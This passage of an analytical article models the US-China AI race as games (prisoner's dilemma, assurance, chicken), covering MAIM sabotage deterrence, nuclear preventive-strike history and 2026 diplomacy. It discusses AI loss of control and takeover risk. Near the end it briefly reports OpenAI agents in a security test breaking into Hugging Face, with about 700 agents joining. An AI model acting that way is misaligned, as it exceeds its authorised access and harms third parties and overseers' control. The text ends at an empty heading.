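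### How likely doom has to be

These arguments leave open how dangerous ASI must be before the game changes. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, gives a formula. The post, written by a philosophy teacher, assumes that the first ASI settles everything. If the makers of that ASI keep control of it, they gain W and the other side loses W. If they lose control, which happens with probability d, both sides get the doom payoff D, a large negative number. If nobody builds ASI, nothing changes.

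| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Neither builds (R) | 0 |
| Only this side builds (T) | (1 − d)W − d\|D\| |
| Both build (P) | −d\|D\| |
| Only the rival builds (S) | −(1 − d)W − d\|D\| |

When both build, each is equally likely to win or lose W, so only the risk of doom remains. P is above S unless doom is certain. T is above R as long as the expected gain from winning exceeds the expected loss from doom. The game therefore changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when

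d > W/(W + |D|).

The crossover is at 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if doom is 9 times as bad, and 1% if doom is 99 times as bad.

The post is a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued that the logic of nuclear deterrence does not carry over to AGI. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but people who fear AGI think that building it is the same as "firing" it. A country that holds back also can't retaliate after the other side has won. So Ash thought restraint would make sense only if the chance of doom were well above 50%. According to the formula, the threshold is that high only for someone who thinks doom is no worse than victory is good.

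The crossover does not depend on how bad it is to lose, so fear of losing cannot turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But it can greatly increase the trust a state needs before it should hold back. With W = 10, D = −90 and d = 20%, twice the crossover, a state whose payoff from losing is −10 should hold back if it is at least 44% confident that its rival will too. The threshold rises to 71% if the payoff from losing is −50, and to 80% if losing is as bad as doom. Ash's worry is therefore a good reason to demand strong verification, but not to call the game a prisoner's dilemma.

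In this model a lone builder is certain to win, so a second racer adds no danger, and harmony, in which each side refrains whatever the other does, arises only if doom is certain. According to the author's comment under the post, this changes if the loser's AI could also escape control. Each extra project would then add its own danger, and harmony would arise at high levels of risk.

### Leaders and laggards

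The models so far treat the two rivals as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) puts one ahead. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence, but the paper's equations are public, so anyone can check what follows from them.

Each state either races or pauses. A win by a racing state carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, while a win by a pausing state is safe. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. The harm from losing control, C, falls on both states and can be larger than 1, so a catastrophe can be worse than victory is good, which the 2016 model did not allow.

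Write s for the safety of a racing project (0.85), σ for the uncertainty about the outcome of the race, and k for (1 − s)/σ, which measures how much racing improves a state's odds. Let v be the rival's chance of winning if both choose the same policy. A state pauses alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−k))v/(1 − s) − 1,

and it pauses even against a racing rival if

C ≥ sW(e^k − 1)v/(1 − s) − 1.

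Both thresholds rise with v, so the state that is behind must fear catastrophe more before it will pause. The table shows the effect when the winner takes everything (W = 1) and there is little uncertainty (σ = 0.1).

| | Both race | Only the laggard races | Both pause, or both race | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal rivals** | C below 1.6 | never | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| **Leader has an 88% chance at equal pace** | C below 1.4 | C from 1.4 to 3.6 | never | C above 3.6 |

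Roussel and colleagues call these four worlds Preemption, Subversion, Trust and Safe Harmony. Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma, and Trust is the assurance game.

In subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races, and neither is making a mistake. If C is 2 and both race, the leader has an 88% chance of winning, but there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the leader pauses while the laggard races, the leader's chance of winning falls to 62%, but the risk falls to under 6%, because only a win by the laggard can now end in catastrophe. The leader prefers this even though its rival is racing. The laggard's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%, which makes racing worth the risk. This resembles what happened with biological weapons after 1969, when only the Soviet Union armed. Reassuring the laggard would not help, because it already believes that the leader has paused.

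Restraint is easier when competition is less winner-takes-all. If W falls to 0.7, equal rivals can sustain a mutual pause once C reaches 0.8, instead of 1.6. Doubling σ to 0.2 has about the same effect, because a state that isn't sure a sprint will succeed has less reason to risk one.

The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Median forecasts of extinction itself are often around 5%, while respondents to an earlier survey gave a 31% chance to a bad or extremely bad outcome. If the risk were 5%, a mutual pause between equal rivals would become stable at a C of 2.9 instead of 1.6, so a pause could still be stable if the researchers are too pessimistic. In this model, though, a safer race is also slower, which reduces the effect of lowering the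 risk.

The word "pause" is a little misleading, because when two states pause in the equations, one of them still wins, getting ASI safely and keeping the advantage. The model therefore supports slow, careful development more directly than the moratorium the paper argues for. Under a true moratorium, a leader would give up its likely victory, so it might be harder to persuade than the table suggests.

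### The argument that breakout is too easy

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, rejected the idea of a safety treaty. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes his argument that governments alert enough to take the dangers seriously would also see that a lead of a few months could be permanent. He argued that "breakout" from an agreement would then be too easy, because each side would be strongly tempted to race ahead and would fear that the other was about to do so.

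The temptation to break out and the fear that a rival will are separate claims. If g > c, the temptation matters and restraint depends on retaliation, which comes too late if a cheat is likely to reach AGI before anyone notices (h close to 1). If g < c, a government does not want to break out of an agreement that others are keeping, however easy it would be. Fear could still start a race, because when S is very bad, even a small doubt about the rival is too much. Aschenbrenner's argument is strong evidence that an agreement would be fragile near the end of a race, but it doesn't show that the governments are in a prisoner's dilemma.

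Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues more formally that the size of the catastrophe cannot deter anyone. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, costs 10 to deploy, and has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe that means a loss of 200 for everybody. A state that deploys first expects 50 − 100 − 10 = −60. If it lets its rival deploy first, it expects −100. The expected loss of 100 from the catastrophe appears in both results and cancels out, so the state deploys even though it expects to be worse off than if AGI had never arrived. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the suicide region, which grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

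The cancellation is correct, and it also occurs in RAND's model, where c drops out of P − S. But it only applies when comparing leading with following, which is the right comparison for a state that is sure somebody will deploy. If nobody deploys, both states get 0, which is better than −60, so a state that was sure its rival would wait would also wait. By the definitions used for the other cases, the suicide region is an assurance game in which trust has failed, and a worse catastrophe turns more prisoner's dilemmas into assurance games.

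Tan responds to RAND's model by arguing that it describes the situation before a race begins, and that once a race is under way, the rival's acceleration is the default. This is a claim about how likely the rival is to stop, not about what either side wants. It may well be true, but verification and visible pauses could change that likelihood, which they could not do in a prisoner's dilemma.

A harder problem arises when each state thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's, because fear of catastrophe then becomes a reason to hurry. If a state expects a 40% risk of catastrophe from its own system and 60% from its rival's, with a loss of 200 in either case, deploying first is worth an extra 40 to it. Tan suggests making developers liable for the damage and sharing the winner's gains. In RAND's terms, sharing the gains reduces g by narrowing the gap between A and B.

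### Players who prefer a race

In all these models, both sides would rather hold back together than race together (R > P). People who want to build AGI quickly might reject this assumption. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe two reasons for building it quickly. First, if AGI works as intended, it could cure diseases and speed up economic growth, so each year of delay would be another year without those benefits. Second, safety research may itself need more capable systems, both to study and to use as researchers, in which case slowing down would not make AGI much safer.

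To include this in RAND's model, let c be the harm from acceleration minus the benefit of getting AGI sooner. If the benefit is slightly larger than the harm, say c = −5, the payoffs become T = 81, P = 65, R = 60 and S = 49, which is deadlock. Abraham and colleagues call a negative c implausible, which is fair under their definition, because they count only the dangers of speed.

Deadlock is also possible in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* if the benefit of winning is greater than the harm of losing. If winning is worth 10, losing −4 and doom −90, the game is deadlock when the chance of doom is below about 3%, a prisoner's dilemma between 3% and 10%, and an assurance game above 10%. So two people who agree on the payoffs can disagree about which game it is if one puts the chance of doom at 2% and the other at 12%. The two sides can also be in different positions, because a side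 that is more likely to win can be in deadlock while its rival is not.

A leader's own payoffs may also differ from the country's. One reader of the post points out that fast progress towards ASI could decide whether an ageing leader dies or lives for a very long time. A leader who believed this might prefer a race even if it was bad for the country, and a model that treats each state as a single player would miss that. Roussel and colleagues say they also leave out domestic politics, and note that a party facing an election may make choices that a country thinking about the long term would not.

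### Which assumption gives which game

| Assumption | Game | Model |
|---|---|---|
| The gain from speed exceeds the shared risk (g > c) | Prisoner's dilemma | Abraham and colleagues |
| The shared risk exceeds the gain from speed (g < c) | Assurance | Abraham and colleagues |
| A race is likely to bring war, loss of control or tyranny at home | Assurance | Katzke and Futerman |
| The chance of doom is above W/(W + \|D\|) | Assurance | *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* |
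| Somebody is certain to deploy AGI | A race, even if both would rather wait | Tan |
| One racer adds little danger, but two add a lot | Chicken | RAND's model with c1 and c2 |
| One racer is already too dangerous, and a second adds a lot more | Harmony | RAND's model with c1 and c2 |
| The leader fears catastrophe, and the laggard sees a chance to catch up | Harmony for the leader, prisoner's dilemma for the laggard | Roussel and colleagues |
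| Getting AGI sooner is worth more than the added risk | Deadlock | RAND's model with a negative c |

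## Attacking a rival's programme: chicken in nuclear history and in AI

In most models of the AI race, each state chooses only whether to speed up. But a state can also attack its rival's programme with malware, saboteurs or bombs, or threaten to do so. Katzke and Futerman counted such an attack as a danger of racing. If the worst outcome is that the threatened state keeps building and the other carries out its threat, the game is chicken.

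In this example the builder's payoff comes first, and 4 is best.

| | Rival backs off | Rival stands by its threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Builder stops** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Builder presses on** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

The builder usually moves first, and the rival can see what it does. If the builder presses on, the rival can attack for a payoff of 1 or back off for a payoff of 2, so it backs off. A builder that foresees this will ignore the rival's threat to attack. To be believed, the rival must either commit itself in advance, for instance by staking its reputation on an attack, or prefer attacking to living with the finished programme. If it does prefer attacking, its payoffs of 1 and 2 are swapped, and the builder does better to stop.

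Let q be the chance that the programme, left alone, will do the rival great harm, L the size of that harm, e the share of the danger that an attack would remove, and K the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. The rival prefers attacking if

q × e × L > K.

With q = 50%, L = 100 and e = 50%, an attack prevents an expected loss of 25. A rival will attack if it expects to lose 10 from retaliation and back off if it expects to lose 40.

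### The Chinese bomb, 1963–64

President Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be intolerable. In January 1963 he told the National Security Council that the main purpose of the test ban talks with Moscow was to halt or delay the Chinese bomb. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified papers to trace what his officials then considered.

In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed options that ranged from propaganda and sabotage to a blockade, conventional air raids and a tactical nuclear weapon. But their acting chairman, General Curtis LeMay, called overt force unrealistic, because China might break any promise it made under pressure and an attack by the United States alone could escalate. The chiefs thought Soviet help might make China give in quickly. When the American envoy Averell Harriman raised the subject in Moscow that July, however,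 Khrushchev replied that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained.

In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether China would shoot down planes carrying 300 to 500 men as far inland as Baotou, where the CIA thought China had a plutonium reactor. In December the chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing. The plan required many flights, which is probably why they also suggested studying a nuclear attack.

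Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, did the first careful analysis. In October 1963 he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could strike China and China could not strike back at American territory. The following April he estimated that an attack would delay the Chinese programme by perhaps four or five years. American bombers might miss undiscovered sites, and China would probably rebuild underground and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. In terms of the formula, he thought L and e were smaller, and K larger, than Kennedy had assumed.

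On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson approved his advisers' view that letting China test a nuclear bomb was better than taking "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They still hoped for Soviet help, but ten days later the Soviet ambassador showed no interest. The presidential election, only weeks away, gave Johnson another reason for caution. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

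Fallout from the test showed that American intelligence had been wrong about the programme. The bomb contained enriched uranium, not plutonium. A plant at Lanzhou had been producing the uranium since January, although Robert Johnson had thought it might never be finished. A raid on Baotou alone would have left the Lanzhou plant intact.

Washington behaved like a player in chicken who gives way, but a loss of nerve only partly explains its choice. By 1964 the president's advisers no longer agreed that a Chinese bomb would be a disaster. George Rathjens, an official at the arms control agency, still thought Robert Johnson had underestimated the danger, because losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than China. A president who shared that view might have accepted more risk.

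The case also provides little evidence about whether a threat would have worked, since Washington never made one openly. In September 1964 an assistant secretary of state suggested that a speech might hint at an attack. Robert Johnson objected that a warning would help China defend its sites and justify its bomb. A government that wants to keep the option of a surprise attack has to give up much of the deterrent value of a threat.

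### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed a French-built reactor at Osirak in Iraq before it started operating. The raid took less than two minutes. Many American officials later credited it with keeping Iraq from having nuclear weapons in the 1991 Gulf War.

Reiter disputes this in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. A bomb needs at least 5 kilograms of plutonium, and estimates of what the Osiraq reactor could have made in a year ranged from 1 kilogram (the CIA) to 8 (Israel). Making enough for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, in front of French technicians who worked there daily. France could then have cut off the fuel.

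After the raid, Saddam Hussein freed his leading nuclear physicist from detention and told him to build a weapon in secret. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the nuclear non-proliferation treaty so that inspectors would confirm that the reactor was in ruins, while the weapons work went on elsewhere.

Jeremy Tamsett makes the best argument on the other side, which Reiter sets out to answer. He argued that the raid forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriching uranium, which it had not mastered by 1991. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, accepts that the new route was harder and slower, but finds that the raid set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Reiter thinks Saddam had already ordered a bomb in 1979, though his source is a scientist whom several colleagues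 have accused of exaggerating. On either account, Iraq tried much harder after the raid, and it was the 1991 war that stopped the programme.

Osirak was not a game of chicken, because Israel preferred attacking to waiting. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was already fighting Iran, which kept K low. Iraq carried on with the reactor even though it had reason to take the danger seriously. In April 1979 saboteurs, whom Reiter identifies as Israeli agents, had damaged the reactor's cores at a factory in France. But Iraq would lose the reactor by giving in as well as by being attacked, and if it carried on, the attack might not come or might fail. A credible threat therefore stops a builder only if the builder also expects an attack to leave it clearly worse off than stopping would.

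*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, lists only three arguable cases of limited attacks on nuclear sites by then: Norway in 1942–43, Osirak, and Syria in 2007. (Israel and the United States bombed Iranian sites in June 2025.) Braut-Hegghammer suggests that an attack may discourage a country that has barely begun, because starting again looks too expensive. A country that has already mastered the technology can rebuild faster and has a new reason to want the weapon. By this reasoning, the American and Chinese AI industries would be poor targets, since both have thousands of people who know how to rebuild.

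### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed to make such attacks the basis of peace between the AI powers. Under their scheme, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by methods ranging from covertly spoiling a training run to physically destroying datacentres. Rivals have a reason to attack because a state that built ASI could use it to dominate them, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that once all sides understand this, no state will make the attempt.

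The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither nuclear power dares to strike first because the other could still destroy it. The comparison is loose, because MAD threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses MAD's logic, since MAD kept the peace by making a first strike pointless, while MAIM makes first strikes a standing policy. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the parallel was only a teaching aid, and compare MAIM instead to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

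IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sets out the argument in steps. If China expects American ASI to leave it powerless, it will sabotage the project, and the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. In this argument, only the United States has the preferences of a player in chicken. China would rather attack than give way, so its threat is credible. If China also feared war more than American dominance, the United States could win by committing itself first, perhaps by threatening massive retaliation for any sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, call that strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than a MAIM regime without agreed limits.

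#### Where to draw the line

A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but a country could approach ASI in steps that are each too small to justify a war. Wildeford and Delaney therefore doubt that China would know when to act. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the red line at a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research entirely on their own. They expect getting from there to ASI to take months or years, long enough to respond. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, has argued that it might take only days or weeks.

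Hendrycks and Khoja add that a line can be vague and still deter. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But everyone already regards such an attack as hostile, whereas training AI is an ordinary commercial activity, and researchers may hand their work over to AI gradually. The line between helping researchers and replacing them could then be as easy to cross gradually as the one it is meant to improve on.

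#### Finding and destroying the targets

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, frontier AI is easy to attack at present because it depends on huge datacentres that give off too much heat to hide easily underground, laboratories with weak security, and fragile chip supply chains. Wildeford and Delaney answer that companies could spread training over many sites, move it after an attack, and rebuild what they had lost. Mazarr thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons.

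These views partly describe different times. A few large sites may be vulnerable today, but a country that expects sabotage has a strong reason to disperse them. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to agree not to protect their projects in ways that would alarm rivals, and they point out that a country that adds such protection anyway spends money and time it could have used for research. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, a MAIM regime also needs clear escalation rules, datacentres far from cities and openness about AI infrastructure. So the regime is partly an agreement to remain vulnerable, which requires some of the trust that deterrence was supposed to replace.

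#### Whether sabotage would deter anyone

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised the problem that a state that stops its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, as Iraq illustrates. Suppose that finishing is worth 100 to a builder, stopping is worth 0, and successful sabotage wastes an investment of 10. The builder should press on if sabotage has more than about a 9% chance of failing. If successful sabotage would also start a conflict in which the builder would lose another 100, the builder should press on only if sabotage has more than a 52% chance of failing.

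The danger of escalation therefore makes the threat more frightening but also harder to believe, because the attacker would suffer too. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a builder that nothing could deter. Small attacks would slow the builder down and show that larger ones might follow, and the builder's refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to ASI would create.

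Some of those dangers would exist even if no one planned sabotage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. But a policy of sabotage would add to the dangers by giving each side a reason to treat every network failure as a possible attack.

#### How fast the danger arrives

Much of this dispute is about q and L, the chance and size of the harm that a rival expects from ASI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a sudden leap, while Mazarr expects many small steps, spread unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would be worth a war. James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), doubts that AGI could make a nuclear power safe from retaliation, because nobody could realistically test a plan to destroy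 all of an enemy's weapons at once, and the enemy could use decoys or other means of delivery. Karl Mueller warns in the same volume that governments act on what they believe, so a false belief that a rival is about to escape retaliation could cause an attack as easily as a true one.

Mazarr would have both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and disperse and protect their computing. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends resilience over trying to win the race or slow it down. Dispersal lowers e, which makes an attack less tempting, but it also protects a reckless builder. That drawback is serious if Hendrycks and colleagues are right about the leap, and minor if Mazarr is right about the small steps.

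### Root's sequence of games

In the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) first models the United States and China as playing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but sabotage is each country's dominant strategy, so both choose it.

Whether this game or chicken is the right one may depend on the kind of sabotage. Quietly corrupting a training run is cheap and easy to deny, so a country might well do it whatever its rival does. If both countries bombed datacentres, they could end up in a war that both would much rather have avoided.

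Root then adds repeated rounds, the option of a pre-emptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible. Each addition makes the competition worse. The effect of repetition is surprising, because restraint could last in RAND's earlier repeated model if each country could retaliate in time. But the two results need not conflict, since a wonder weapon or a disarming strike could end the contest before anyone retaliated.

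The last version adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AGI to more countries. These could create the conditions for cooperation against proliferation. Suppose that each year of racing brings a 2% chance of catastrophe, which adds up to 11% over six years. In the LessWrong model of the AI race, a government that thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good moves from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game when the risk reaches 10%. It will keep racing if it considers only the next year's risk. If it looks six years ahead, it will prefer mutual restraint to winning, although it will still need to trust its rival.

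Root's result is therefore a reason to cooperate only if governments consider the accumulated risk before they take it, and only if stopping the sabotage would reduce the danger. If sabotage mainly delayed reckless projects, ending it could make some of the risks worse.

### Showing that an advantage will not be used

A leading state could also try to remove its rivals' reason for attacking. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a future in which the United States gains an overwhelming advantage from AI and its adversaries fear "trampling", meaning that it would use this advantage to threaten their survival. The United States would like to show that it would not do this, so that nobody starts a war to stop it.

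But an aggressive government would want to send the same reassuring signal. In a simple version of the game, the United States knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but its rival does not. The United States sends a signal, and the rival attacks or waits. If the rival waits, the United States gains its advantage and decides how to use it.

Suppose a preventive war is worth 0 to the United States and gaining the advantage in peace is worth 60. An aggressive government gets another 40 by trampling. If a convincing signal costs 50, a restrained government and an aggressive one will both pay for it. If it costs 70, only the aggressive one will. A sunk cost, meaning money that is gone whatever happens later, therefore cannot prove restraint, because the aggressive government has more to gain from being left alone. The same is true of later costs that do not depend on what the government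 does.

A penalty that applies only to trampling works differently. If the United States would lose 50 by trampling, even an aggressive government would rather not, and its rival no longer needs to know which kind it faces. Patell and Guest discuss two ways to create such a penalty:

- **Tying hands.** The government makes a public promise and suffers if it breaks it. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Other countries would have little power to punish a state that no longer needed them.
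- **Escrow.** The government hands over valuable assets and gets them back only if it keeps its word. This does not depend on anyone's outrage, but governments have almost no experience of using it for this purpose.

Either penalty may prove too small. If AI made trampling worth 400 instead of 40, a penalty of 50 would no longer deter it. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. There is also a type shift problem, in which a sincere government could lose the next election or change its mind once it has the power.

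The most convincing step would be to make trampling impossible, for example by building only AI systems that lack the necessary abilities or refuse to help. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. A rival would have to verify that the systems it knows about have these limits and that no secret ones exist. Developers cannot yet make AI reliably refuse requests. Even a system that refused to plan an attack might invent something useful for one, or help to build a successor that did not refuse.

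No single measure is likely to be enough if an overwhelming American advantage is certain. Patell and Guest think several together might be, and the task is easier if the advantage is uncertain. Suppose China would attack only if it saw more than a 10% chance of being trampled. If it was sure the United States would gain such an advantage, it would need at least 90% confidence in American restraint to hold off. If it saw a 50% chance that such an advantage was possible, and a 60% chance that the United States would get it if so, it could wait even if it saw a one-in-three chance that the United States would use it. Modest steps could then matter, such as regular diplomacy or writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how American AI should behave.

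Hendrycks and Khoja are more pessimistic. They think states cannot trust a rival with ASI, and that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by American promises. That is probably right for a bare promise from a country that is sure to dominate, but it is less convincing if breaking the promise carries a real penalty and the country's advantage is in doubt.

Rivals would still have another motive for attacking, because even a government that means them no harm can lose control of its AI. To reassure them about that risk, it would have to show that its systems were safe.

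## Frontier AI: what governments, companies and voters want

The formal models don't specify how much each player values winning or how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. Nobody outside the US and Chinese governments has their secret papers on AI, so the evidence is limited to plans, speeches, export rules, spending and polls. A wish to lead suggests that a player would race even if its rival held back (T > R). A fear of falling behind shows only that it would rather race than hold back alone (P > S), which is true in both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game. Interest in mutual limits suggests that it prefers joint restraint to a race (R > P), which would rule out deadlock.

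### What Washington wants

American officials say they want to lead in AI. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. In September 2026 Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The same month he called fears about AI a hoax and told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control the technology, according to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026).

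The export rules fit a race for a decisive advantage less well. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its best, in return for a share of the revenue. A government that expected the next year or two to settle everything would have little reason to allow such sales. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including those for chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The H200 stayed on sale. The US government seems to want both a lead over China and income from selling it chips.

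Washington's complaints about copying show more fear of falling behind. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, his science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on that scale, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters reported in November that one American official said Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

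If the official is right, a lead is hard to keep and therefore less valuable to win. American developers would also lose less by slowing down than they fear, because rivals who learn from their models would slow down too.

The administration has shown little sign of wanting mutual limits, but it has held back its own companies. Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for 19 days, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system. These steps bound only American companies and may have been meant to keep dangerous abilities away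 from foreigners, but they still show that the administration does not put speed above everything else.

### What Beijing wants

Chinese plans put more weight on using AI than on reaching AGI first. A 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on using AI in industry, science and public services, and targets more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that China must become self-reliant in AI chips and software. He also called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI risks.

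According to the Chinese account of Xi's talks with Trump in September 2026, Xi said that AI must stay under human control and that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other". This sounds like interest in mutual limits, but a government that wanted the United States to relax its export controls would say the same thing. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) interpreted Xi's aims at the May summit similarly, as buying time and heading off new tariffs and controls.

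China's purchases are better evidence of what it wants than its speeches. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200 chips because it was trying to build its own, and that it was probably many years behind. In January Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also put China several years behind in producing frontier chips, and he expected the critical period for powerful AI to fall within those years (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A government that shared his timetable and wanted to win would presumably buy every chip it could get. Beijing seems to care more about not depending on American suppliers. But it may also distrust American chips, and Chinese companies could rent better ones abroad, so the small number of orders doesn't prove that China isn't racing.

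Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than the official plans. Roussel and colleagues note that critics of a moratorium point to Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, who announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. The Chinese government could stop such a project but has not.

### The talks of 2026

The US and Chinese governments held AI talks during trade consultations just before Xi's visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the summit on 24 September they agreed to a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, and to a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would count.

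Hours before the meeting, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. Both leaders rejected calls from the American tech industry for a slower pace, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026).

In November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement, but that American laboratories still had to keep their lead.

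None of these agreements limits what either country may build. An incident channel is useful even to governments in deadlock, because both want to avoid a war caused by a misunderstanding. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles. The pledge on military decisions probably requires little sacrifice, because few generals want to hand such decisions to a machine, whatever the enemy does. So the talks show that both governments want to avoid accidents, but not that they prefer a mutual slowdown to a race.

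Exchanging test methods might matter more in the long run. If both governments saw the same evidence that advanced AI systems were hard to control, both could raise their estimates of the risk. In the formal models, that change can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

### What chief executives say

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Within nine hours Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly endorsed the idea, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

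Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had already signed a statement in 2023 that compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that Amodei and Musk have put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more, while Altman called the risk "not zero" and Hassabis called it probably non-negligible. By that post's formula, risks of this size make the race an assurance game if doom is much worse than winning is good.

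Amodei's position changed during 2026, which helps separate his preferences from his beliefs. In January he wrote that democracies had to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor. In September he still worried about China, but AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, and he had concluded that safety work needed time to catch up. There had also been alarming incidents, including one in July when OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

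Amodei said that American companies could slow down by no more than their lead over China. If the lead is eight months, the companies can delay by six months in total and still be ahead, so they lose little by slowing down even if China does not. A ten-month delay would put them behind, and they would accept it only if they trusted China to slow down too. Between the American companies and China, he is therefore describing a harmony game for delays up to the length of the lead and an assurance game for longer ones.

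This is also why he wants to deny China chips. A longer lead leaves more time for safety. But Beijing can easily see the same policy as an attempt to dominate, which is another example of the security dilemma.

### What companies do

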